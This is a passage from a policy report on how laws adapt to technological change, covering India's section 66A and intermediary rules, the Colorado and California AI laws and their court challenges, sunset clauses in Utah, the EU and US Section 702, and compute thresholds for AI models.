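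The judges traced the wording of section 66A to a 1935 British law on offensive telephone calls. India's Parliament had thus applied language written for the telephone to a medium in which one message can reach millions of strangers. But the judges struck the section down because it was too vague and covered too much lawful speech, faults it would also have had in 1935.

The Supreme Court kept section 79, which protects intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's content. An intermediary lost this protection if it failed to remove unlawful material after "receiving actual knowledge" of it or after a notice from the government. Before the judgment, companies had to decide whether material was unlawful, as Hariharan (2015) explains. The court held that "actual knowledge" means knowledge of a court order. WILMAP's *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* points out that a request from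 a private person is therefore not enough. The unlawful act must also fall within the grounds on which India's constitution permits limits on speech, according to LiveLaw's *Summary of the Judgment in Shreya Singhal vs Union of India*.

The wording only just allows this reading. A company that receives a complaint learns that someone considers a post unlawful, but only a court can settle whether it is. The judges also reasoned that, in practice, companies such as Google and Facebook cannot judge the merits of each of the millions of requests they receive. Faced with the same growth in online content, Brazil's Supreme Court later went the opposite way and found a similar rule inadequate.

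### Prosecutions under a section that no longer applied

Police continued to register cases under section 66A, which LegalFly's *Case Summary*, among others, calls a "zombie law". The People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, asked the Supreme Court to intervene. On 15 February 2019 the judges ordered that every high court receive a copy of the 2015 judgment, and that state governments pass it on to their police.

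The next month, four years after the ruling, the High Court of Madhya Pradesh (2019) sent the judgment to its district judges and asked them to inform all judicial officers under their control about it.

The problem continued after the circulars. In 2021 the same group told the Supreme Court that 745 section 66A cases were still pending in district courts in 11 states on 10 March of that year. The count came from the Zombie Tracker, a database that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights organisation, had built from court records. According to the tracker, police in those states had registered more than 1,300 new cases since the section was struck down. The true number was probably higher, because the tracker covered only 11 of India's 28 states.

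Justice Rohinton Nariman, who had written the 2015 judgment, called the situation shocking. On 14 July 2021 the home ministry asked the states to stop registering such cases and to withdraw existing ones. On 12 October 2022, more than seven years after section 66A became invalid, the Supreme Court ordered that nobody be prosecuted under it, and that police and courts delete it from pending cases that also involved other offences.

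### Section 79 under newer rules

The government has gradually weakened the Supreme Court's reading of section 79 through delegated rulemaking. Its Information Technology Rules of February 2021 followed the judgment in part, requiring platforms to remove content within 36 hours of a court order or a government notice. But they also gave platforms 24 hours to act on a complaint from someone shown nude or impersonated, including in "artificially morphed" images. That duty begins with a private complaint, which the Court had said was not enough to require removal. Brazil's Congress had made a similar exception, but in India it came from a ministry.

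Government notices became much easier to send in 2024, when the home ministry opened Sahyog, an online portal through which central and state agencies, including the police, send removal notices under section 79. X Corp, which owns the social network X, challenged this in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that the government had created a second system of censorship without the safeguards of section 69A. Those safeguards were part of the reason the Supreme Court upheld the blocking power in section 69A in 2015.

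The High Court dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. Justice M. Nagaprasanna held that *Shreya Singhal* had dealt with the 2011 rules and could not simply be applied to the 2021 rules. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on a right to free speech that the constitution gives to citizens. X said it would appeal.

The first argument is weak. In 2015 the Supreme Court narrowed section 79 of the Act itself as well as the rules made under it. The section's wording had not changed since, and a ministry cannot widen a statute by replacing its own rules. The 2015 judgment supports the High Court's result better than it supports the High Court's reasoning, because the Supreme Court kept government notices as a trigger alongside court orders. The Supreme Court probably did not foresee a portal that would let police forces across the country send such notices.

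In October 2025 the government amended the rules so that, from 15 November, only senior officials could issue notices, which had to give reasons, and a higher official had to review them every month. But the next amendment, dated 10 February 2026 and in force since 20 February, cut the time for obeying an order or notice from 36 hours to three, and the time for acting on complaints about intimate images from 24 hours to two. It also requires labels on "synthetically generated information", which covers realistic AI-made pictures, sound and video. A large platform that knowingly allows unlabelled material breaches its duty of care, and can lose its protection even if no court or official has contacted it.

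For labelling at least, the rules have replaced the Supreme Court's test with the platform's own judgement. A platform may formally contest a notice, but the three-hour deadline leaves it little time to do anything but obey.

### What the printed law tells its readers

The text of the PNR Directive still requires states to keep every passenger's data for five years, which is no longer the law. The Data Protection Board advises officials to interpret the list of passenger data narrowly "even where this goes against a plain reading of the actual headings". The advice is accurate, but officials who follow it must distrust the directive's wording.

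In India the problem affected even a section that the Supreme Court had struck down. The attorney general told the judges in 2021 that printed copies of the Act still contained section 66A, with only a footnote saying it was invalid, and that police officers registering a case saw the section and missed the footnote. The 2022 order therefore requires anyone who reprints the section to tell readers that it is unconstitutional. Section 79 has no such warning, and readers could not tell from the words "actual knowledge" that they refer to a court order.

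The harm depends partly on how many people have to know about the judgment. Germany's passenger information unit has about 100 staff, and once engineers had set the software to delete records after six months, nobody had to remember the new limit. In India, officers in thousands of police stations could open a case under section 66A. Harm is still possible when only a few experts need to know about a judgment. The same German unit processes every incoming flight from the rest of the EU, because the limit on processing those flights depends on how the government assesses a threat and is not a number that software can apply.

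A legislature can correct the text, and the EU has done so in part. Regulation 2025/13, on the identity data that airlines collect at check-in, lists criteria for selecting flights within the EU. The Data Protection Board considers these criteria consistent with the judgment, and they take precedence over the directive where the two overlap. The regulation did not amend the directive's article on five-year storage.

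## US state AI laws in court: Colorado and California

Companies have challenged American state laws on AI much sooner than anyone challenged the EU's passenger data rules, often before the laws applied to anybody. Colorado replaced its main AI law five weeks after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it, and before any judge had ruled on whether it was valid. California defended its laws in court, where it lost two on election deepfakes and has so far kept one on training data. The challengers in both states argued that the laws went too far, not that they were out of date.

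### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205 in 2024. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state law on AI, and its core was a duty of reasonable care on those who develop or deploy "high-risk" systems. The duty concerned algorithmic discrimination in "consequential decisions", such as those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports that companies would also have had to carry out impact assessments, adopt risk management policies and make detailed disclosures to the state's attorney general. Any AI system that dealt with consumers would have had to identify itself as AI, even if it made no decisions.

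The Act had little firm support in government. Governor Jared Polis signed it while expressing concern about its effect on the state's AI industry, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who had to enforce it, called it "problematic" (HR Dive, 2026). In 2025 legislators failed to agree on substantive changes and only postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a work group. Its March 2026 draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado AI Policy Work Group, 2026), would have repealed and replaced the Act's provisions.

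### The lawsuit and the agreed pause

xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. Its main argument was that the outputs of an AI model are speech, so a ban on algorithmic discrimination would make developers change what their models say to suit the state. The Act did not count it as discrimination when a system widened the diversity of a pool of applicants or redressed past discrimination. To xAI, this exception showed that Colorado was imposing its own side of a public controversy. The company also argued that the Act was too vague, violated equal protection and burdened business outside Colorado.

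The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with its own complaint, alleging that the disclosure rules compelled companies to speak and that the discrimination rules required them to consider race and sex. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025. That order set up a task force to challenge state laws it considered "onerous" and directed agencies to withhold funding from states that regulate AI, according to Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026).

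On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted a joint motion that Colorado supported. McDermott's headline describes this as a federal court blocking the Act, which makes an agreed pause sound like a defeat for the state. Chung reasoned that a pause would save the parties money, would not harm outsiders and was in the public interest. He did not assess any of the constitutional claims.

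Under the order, xAI must request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under the law. The injunction would ban enforcement while the case continues. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs on or before the 14th day after the court decides that request. These terms cover the 2024 Act and any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

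To win a preliminary injunction, xAI would have had to show that it was likely to succeed, and the injunction might have protected only xAI. The agreed pause didn't require xAI to show this, and its wording isn't limited to the company. Because only the attorney general enforces the law, the attorney general's agreement suspended it for every company in the state.

### The replacement law

Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the new law with the 2024 Act, using McDermott's comparison and the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The description of the old "substantial factor" test comes from GLACIS (2026), a compliance company's guide.

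| Subject | The 2024 Act | The 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated decision-making technology: anything that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person |
| Link to the decision | A "substantial factor" | A "non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome |
| Discrimination | A duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies, and courts divide fault between developer and deployer |
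| Checks and records | Impact assessments, risk policies and disclosures to the attorney general | Records that companies keep for three years |
| After an adverse decision | The principal reasons, how far AI contributed, and the sources of the data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and of the technology's part in it, with further details on request |
| Reconsideration | Correction of data and human review | The same, but human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

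Suppose a landlord's screening software confuses an applicant with someone who was once evicted, and the landlord turns her down. The 2024 Act would have required the landlord to assess the software beforehand and tell her the main reasons for the refusal. Under the new Act, the landlord may only need to post a prominent notice on its website before the decision. After the refusal, the landlord must explain the software's role, and she can have the eviction record corrected and ask for a person to review the decision.

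If the software instead gives lower scores to applicants from one ethnic group, the new Act helps her much less. It doesn't require the landlord or the developer to look for the problem in advance. She would have to notice the pattern herself and rely on Colorado's older discrimination law.

The new duties are lighter, but the new trigger seems wider, because an output can be more than trivial without being a substantial factor. The new definition also drops the term "artificial intelligence". To avoid covering every computer, it exempts a list of ordinary tools, including calculators and spell-checkers. Spreadsheets are exempt only if they need human analysis and do not use "machine learning, foundation models, or large language models", so the definition still names current techniques in its exemptions.

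General chatbots are also exempt, as long as nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid this. The exemption may cover much of what xAI offers through Grok, which could make it harder for xAI to show that the new Act injures it. A separate 2026 Colorado law does require chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

### Rules still to come, and a suit on hold

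The new Act leaves much to rules written by Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser. He must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on human review and on the explanations that follow an adverse decision. He may also define the Act's central term, "materially influence", through presumptions and examples. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office dated the first draft 11 August 2026 and promised a revision by 23 September. The revision came out on 6 October.

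At a hearing on 26 October, businesses and consumer groups asked for opposite changes to the draft rules. Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that parts of the draft go beyond the statute. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them. Weiser's office had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that would not bind it. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

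As of 20 November, the Act was still due to start on 1 January (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but the state will not be able to enforce it then. If Weiser adopts the rules on the last permitted day, xAI will have until 29 January to file its motion, and the pause will end 14 days after the court rules on it. Violations during the pause will stay protected from state enforcement after it ends, unless the court changes its order. The pause does not cover private lawsuits under the older discrimination law.

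Companies will also usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the state sues. This concession expires in 2030, so it works as a partial sunset clause. McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new Act.

### California's election deepfake laws

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024. Assembly Bill 2655 required social media platforms to remove deceptive AI-made posts about political candidates near an election if users reported them. Assembly Bill 2839 let people sue those who posted such material, and it required a label on deepfakes meant as satire or parody.

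Christopher Kohls sued the same month. He had used AI to make a parody of Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, and Musk had shared it on X. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). X Corp. and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also brought challenges.

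In October 2024, Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento temporarily blocked almost all of AB 2839 because he found that it probably violated the First Amendment. He severed and left in place only the requirement that audio-only deepfakes carry a spoken disclosure. In August 2025 he gave final judgment against both laws, ruling that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms.

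A 1996 internet statute thus overrode an AI law that was less than a year old. California could answer a First Amendment ruling with a narrower law, perhaps one limited to deliberate lies about how to vote, but no state can amend a federal statute, so it can do little to repair AB 2655 itself. Its remaining hope is the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026) describes a brief the group filed there against the law in March 2026. The legislature does not appear to have re-enacted either law in a narrower form.

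### The training-data law

Assembly Bill 2013, also from September 2024, has fared better. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI that Californians can use to publish a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics that a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the amount of data, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022 and does not exempt small developers.

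xAI sued in late 2025, shortly before the duty began. It argues that its choice of data is a trade secret, so forced publication takes its property without compensation. It also argues that the law is vague and compels it to speak. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the company's description of the law as "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely than political speech. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a milder test than the strict scrutiny that the robocall exception failed in *Barr*, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. His view was provisional, based on a limited record, and did not settle whether the law is valid. Bernal later paused the case while xAI appealed.

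California told the Ninth Circuit that the summaries are factual information about a product and help people compare systems. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents a supporting brief arguing that the public needs to know more about how large companies build these systems. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer what would limit the state's power to demand information. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty remained in force.

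xAI has meanwhile published a summary. It names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and material from third parties. This weakens the trade-secret claim, since so general a list can hardly help a competitor much. It also makes the law less useful. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing will not find out from the summary.

The appeal matters for Colorado because the state has replaced its duty of care with a system based mainly on disclosure. The Justice Department has already attacked the old Act's disclosure rules as compelled speech. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind courts in Colorado, which is in a different circuit, but xAI would cite a favourable one. Simpson warns that the case could undermine transparency laws across the country.

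### Quick correction or leverage?

Colorado's legislature managed only to delay the original Act in 2025. Soon after xAI and the federal government went to court, legislators passed a full replacement within two weeks of its introduction. The litigation can appear to have worked well. The governor and the attorney general had both doubted the original Act, and companies avoided preparing for duties that were unlikely to last.

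The lawsuit explains the new law's timing better than its content. The work group had drafted a bill to repeal and replace the Act before xAI sued, and McDermott says the final law reflects the group's recommendations. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by legislative staff, mentions several task forces that met before the vote. The bill's sponsors likewise credited "years of work", although they had an obvious interest in not crediting xAI. Legislators were also short of time, because the old Act was due to start on 30 June and the session was nearly over. xAI's suit probably made it harder for them to postpone the Act again, but it is difficult to find a provision that they clearly wrote in response.

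The pause is stronger evidence of leverage than the repeal because it covered a replacement law before anyone had introduced one. Legislators then passed a compromise sponsored by senators of both parties, but the state still cannot enforce it until a court rules on one company's motion. Weiser, an elected official, chose to agree to the pause, so the court did not simply impose it on Colorado. He had good reason not to spend money defending an Act that was about to be repealed, but that reason does not apply to the new Act.

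The two sides' resources also differ. The legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 to implement the new Act in the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. The other side was a company owned by one of the world's richest people and backed by the Justice Department. Federal pressure continued after Colorado replaced the original Act. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal of July 2026 still singled out the provisions Colorado had repealed.

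The Justice Department has since backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A judge still refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the company later succeeded in blocking the ban, but it places the block before the ban took effect, which does not fit the court record.

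California's experience also suggests that wealthy challengers don't usually get their way. The state lost on deepfakes because a judge found specific legal faults, and it won the first round on training data against the same company that sued Colorado. Challengers seem to gain the most leverage from litigation when a state settles early, because no judge then has to decide which of their objections are sound.

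An early settlement also leaves legislators with less evidence. The 2024 Act never took effect, so Colorado abandoned impact assessments and the duty of care without finding out how much they would cost or whether they would reduce discrimination.

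## Laws with an expiry date: Utah, the EU and US surveillance powers

A legislature with doubts about a law can pass it for a limited time and decide later whether to keep it, instead of repealing it untested, as Colorado did. Utah did this with its AI law in 2024. The European Union did the same with an exemption that let companies scan private messages for child abuse material, as has the US Congress since 2008 with a power to spy on foreigners. The European exemption lapsed in April 2026 and the American power in June, because legislators could not agree on a renewal.

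### How an expiry date changes the default

An ordinary statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it, so deadlock preserves it, as it preserved Brazil's Article 19 for years. A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win a vote. Germany's Constitutional Court had a similar effect when it gave Hesse a deadline to replace its police law, although in that case a court chose the date.

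The effect of an expiry date depends on which rule returns when the law ends. If the EU's exemption expires, messaging companies will again be subject to a 2002 ban on reading messages. An expiry date can therefore replace a recent rule with an older one that fits the facts no better.

A legislature can also let only part of a law expire, as Colorado did with the grace period for correcting violations. A duty to review is weaker than full or partial expiry. Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and forbidden practices need changing. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must also evaluate the whole Act and report to the Parliament and the member states' governments, and it may then propose amendments. But if the Commission misses the date, or legislators ignore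 its report, every provision continues to apply. A sunset clause ends a law unless legislators renew it, but does not by itself require officials to gather evidence, as a review clause does. Legislatures often combine the two.

### What scholars expect from temporary laws

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the main case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that they are most useful when a legislature faces a newly recognised risk that it does not yet understand. The legislature can act at once, watch the results and decide again with better information, and a mistake does less harm because it does not last. An expiry date may also lead the government to share more information, since officials who want to keep a programme have to persuade legislators that it works.

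In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes laws that merely expire from laws designed as experiments. An experimental law applies for a set time, usually to a limited group or area, and officials evaluate it so that the legislature can decide whether to extend it to everyone. Ranchordás recommends both kinds for regulating innovation. Critics object that temporary rules make the law less certain, because people cannot plan around a rule that may expire.

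Another drawback is lobbying. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of expiring tax provisions, Rebecca Kysar argues that each deadline gives lawmakers another chance to extract campaign contributions from whoever benefits. Renewal may also become routine, in which case the legislature spends time voting again and learns nothing.

Leaving aside brief stopgaps, the three laws reached seven expiry dates between 2012 and 2026:

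| Law | Expiry date | What the legislature did |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI Policy Act | 1 May 2025 | Extended it to 1 July 2027 and revised the rules |
| EU scanning exemption | 3 August 2024 | Extended it to 3 April 2026, adding little except a reporting format |
| EU scanning exemption | 3 April 2026 | Let it lapse, then passed a narrower version in July |
| Section 702 | 31 December 2012 | Extended it for five years without other changes |
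| Section 702 | 31 December 2017 | Passed a stopgap, then a revised text in January 2018 |
| Section 702 | 31 December 2023 | Passed a stopgap, then a revised text in April 2024 |
| Section 702 | April 2026 | Passed short extensions, then let it lapse on 12 June |

### Utah's one-year law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024, and the legislature scheduled its repeal for exactly a year later. Businesses had to tell customers they were dealing with generative AI if the customers asked. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, had to say so without being asked. A company could not escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI.

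The Act also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "learning laboratory". A company can test a product there under an agreement that temporarily relaxes some state rules, for instance by reducing fines or giving the company time to correct a violation. The office studies what happens and advises the legislature.

In March 2025 legislators passed Senate Bill 332, which moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027. A separate bill narrowed the disclosure duties. A customer now has to ask clearly whether AI is being used, and licensed professionals have to disclose it unprompted only in high-risk interactions, such as when AI gives medical or financial advice. A third law set rules for mental-health chatbots, the first subject the office had studied.

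Of the three cases, Utah's is the closest to what Ranchordás calls an experiment, because the state gave someone the job of learning from it. But legislators voted only about ten months after the Act took effect, when they can hardly have known much about whether disclosure helped anyone. They probably narrowed the duties more because of complaints from business than because of results. The chatbot law is better evidence that the office's work influenced legislation.

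### The EU's scanning exemption

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of communications, did not originally cover internet messaging or web-based e-mail. In December 2020 a new definition of "electronic communications service" brought them in. Companies that had been voluntarily scanning messages for child abuse material could no longer do so lawfully, according to the Council of the EU's *Statement of the Council’s reasons* (2026). The EU's exemption, Regulation 2021/1232, made this scanning lawful again for three years from August 2021, while the EU worked on a permanent law.

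The Commission proposed that permanent law in May 2022, and legislators have been negotiating it since. In April 2024, with no agreement close, the EU extended the exemption by twenty months, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively approves extension of temporary measures* (2024) reports. The extension also required providers to report what they found in a clear format, so that authorities could compile comparable statistics, according to To Vima's *EU extends measure for SMS services to combat child sex abuse*.

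The next renewal began worse. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 December, would have changed only the expiry date, moving it to 3 April 2028. Under the headings for evaluation of the existing law and consultation, the Commission wrote "Not applicable". It also skipped an impact assessment, partly because of the "time-sensitive nature of the issue", although the deadline had been public for more than a year and a half.

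Parliament wanted a narrower exemption, while the governments wanted the old one unchanged. The talks failed on 16 March 2026 (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026)). Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption expired on 3 April.

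Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that Germany's federal police still received more than 10,000 reports of abuse a month after the expiry, slightly fewer than before. The police had warned that reports would fall drastically, but they saw no concrete link between the slight decline and the expiry. Only a little over half of the reports concerned anything criminal.

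Meister concludes that the exemption was unnecessary. The figures do not quite show that, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would carry on scanning. They relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service, while the Council maintained that the legal basis had gone. The lapse is therefore little evidence of what would happen if the largest companies stopped scanning.

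### How the exemption came back

The governments could no longer extend a regulation that had expired, so on 2 July they adopted almost the entire old text as a new one. This moved the file to a second reading, where Parliament now needed an absolute majority of its members, 360 votes, to reject or amend the text, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The bill therefore survived on 9 July, when 314 members voted against it and 276 for it, according to Stan's *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill* (2026).

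The procedure had thus shifted the burden of finding votes again. In March, supporters failed to get the majority they needed to keep the exemption in force. They were still a minority in July, but now their opponents had to find the extra votes. A sunset clause prevents renewal by default only if the rules for re-enactment also prevent it.

Opponents won one large concession. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) records amendments that exclude all messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The earlier text had stated only that nothing in it should weaken such encryption. The governments accepted the change on 23 July, and Regulation 2026/1881 appeared in the official journal on 28 July, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026). The second expiry date produced a revised text,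 but only after a gap of almost four months, and the revision settled a privacy dispute with little reference to how well scanning works.

The new regulation expires on 3 April 2028. Before then, the final text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires providers to report how often each technology wrongly flags a message. Member states must count the reports that reach the police, the children identified and the offenders convicted. The Commission must then assess whether the exemption is proportionate and whether better technology has reduced the errors.

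The Commission's evaluation report is due 18 months after the regulation took effect, around the end of January 2028 and about two months before the exemption expires. The last renewal proposal came three and a half months before expiry and still failed, so the Commission will probably have to propose the next one before its evaluation is ready.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant and to compel American companies to help. McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, an article for the digital rights group EFF, points out that this collection also includes messages Americans exchange with those foreigners. The main dispute in the recent renewals has been whether the FBI should need a warrant to search this material for Americans.

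Congress has used some of the deadlines to change the law. In 2018 it required a court order before the FBI could read such material in certain ordinary criminal investigations. In 2024 it tightened the FBI's internal rules on searches but widened the range of companies that must cooperate. A general warrant requirement failed in the House that year in a 212–212 tie. A deadline gives supporters of a power a chance to expand it and critics a chance to restrict it.

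The 2024 renewal lasted two years. In April 2026 an overnight stand-off over the warrant requirement ended in an extension of about ten days (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026), and Congress later moved the deadline to 12 June. On 5 June a procedural vote failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against another extension, which needed a two-thirds majority. Nineteen Republicans opposed it, including Thomas Massie, who demanded a warrant requirement (DeCamp, *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). The House then went into recess.

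Besides the dispute over the warrant, anger over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting director of national intelligence threatened the bill, as CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported on the day of the vote.

Collection continued after the lapse. A federal court authorises the programme each year, and the law lets collection continue until the current authorisation ends (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Until then, companies still had to hand over data. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this requirement in court and stop supplying data while awaiting a ruling, although people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail.

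### How well the predictions fit

The three cases give limited support to Gersen's argument about information. Utah learned something because it had set up an office to do so. The US administration had a reason to publicise the value of Section 702, and it told the public that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on it. But that figure was chosen to win a vote, which makes it weak evidence, and it does not help anyone decide whether the FBI needs a warrant. The EU had two expiry dates and a reporting duty, but the Commission still proposed a second extension without a fresh evaluation.

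Uncertainty was a problem in Europe, where companies had to choose between stopping and relying on disputed legal grounds. The American law handled this better by letting existing authorisations run out gradually. This makes a lapse less disruptive, but it also weakens the pressure on legislators to renew the law on time, because nothing stops the day after it expires.

These cases offer little evidence for Kysar's warning about contributions, perhaps because no one here was defending a tax break. Critics of Section 702 instead used the deadline as leverage to demand a warrant requirement, which is the kind of review a sunset clause is meant to allow. But others could use it to protest an appointment unrelated to the merits of the power.

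The fairest criticism of sunset clauses is that legislatures renew the laws routinely, but this is only partly true. The 2012 renewal of Section 702 and the EU's 2024 extension fit the criticism well. The two refusals in 2026 do not, and neither legislature would have had to vote if the laws had been permanent.

### Which parts of an AI law suit an expiry date

An expiry date strengthens whoever prefers the rules that would apply if the law lapsed. When the law gives the state a power, as Section 702 does, legislative deadlock favours the people under surveillance, and a government that wants to keep the power has to bargain. Deadlock also favours companies when a law imposes duties on them, because blocking a renewal is usually easier than winning a repeal.

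Expiry dates therefore suit powers and exemptions best. A statute that lets police use self-learning software could grant that power for three years and require them to report errors and results after two. An exemption for companies that test products under supervision, as in Utah, could also expire on a set date, as could a concession that exists only to give companies time to adapt, like Colorado's.

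Expiry dates work less well for duties to prevent harm. A company may not build a proper system for testing its software if the duty could disappear in two years, and courts need time to work out what reasonable care means. Expiry dates also work less well for rights to an explanation or a human review, because someone refused a loan the day after the deadline would have neither. They are even less suitable for definitions, because every other provision that uses an expired definition would fail too. A review clause is safer for all these parts of a law, even though legislators can ignore it.

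A legislature that sets an expiry date should schedule the evaluation to finish early enough for legislators to read it, negotiate and vote before the law expires. The EU's experience suggests allowing at least a year. Expiry dates are therefore too slow for a technical limit that needs adjusting every few months, since each adjustment would require another full round of legislation.

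## Letting officials update the rules: compute thresholds for AI models

A legislature that doesn't want to vote on a technical limit every few months can leave the limit to officials. Several AI laws apply their heaviest duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. These compute thresholds are a good test of this method because developers keep increasing the size of their training runs. The EU lets the European Commission change its threshold, and South Korea leaves the number to its government. California's legislature kept the decision for itself. As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor California appears to have changed its threshold.

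### How to estimate training compute

A compute threshold counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers of language models can estimate the total before training starts from two figures. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameter afterwards. This gives a simple formula:

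training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Model | Calculation | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | California threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Below | Below |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Above | Below |

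The larger model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's. To pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

The second way to estimate compute starts from the hardware. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the Commission's guidance, in which a model trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly half the advertised maximum. A developer who assumed that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum would report a total about a fifth lower.

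Such choices matter for a model close to the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) therefore wanted standard methods of measurement. They also suggested comparing the two estimates, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters to catch false or missing declarations.

### Who may change the number

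| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can veto it |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus other conditions | The government, by amending the enforcement decree | The National Assembly can amend the Act |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, by statute | The governor can veto the bill |

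According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then report serious incidents and assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk.

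The article also states that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold as technology evolves, which Pinsent Masons describes as a statutory duty. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it issues to change or add to minor parts of an EU law. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it could also introduce further thresholds.

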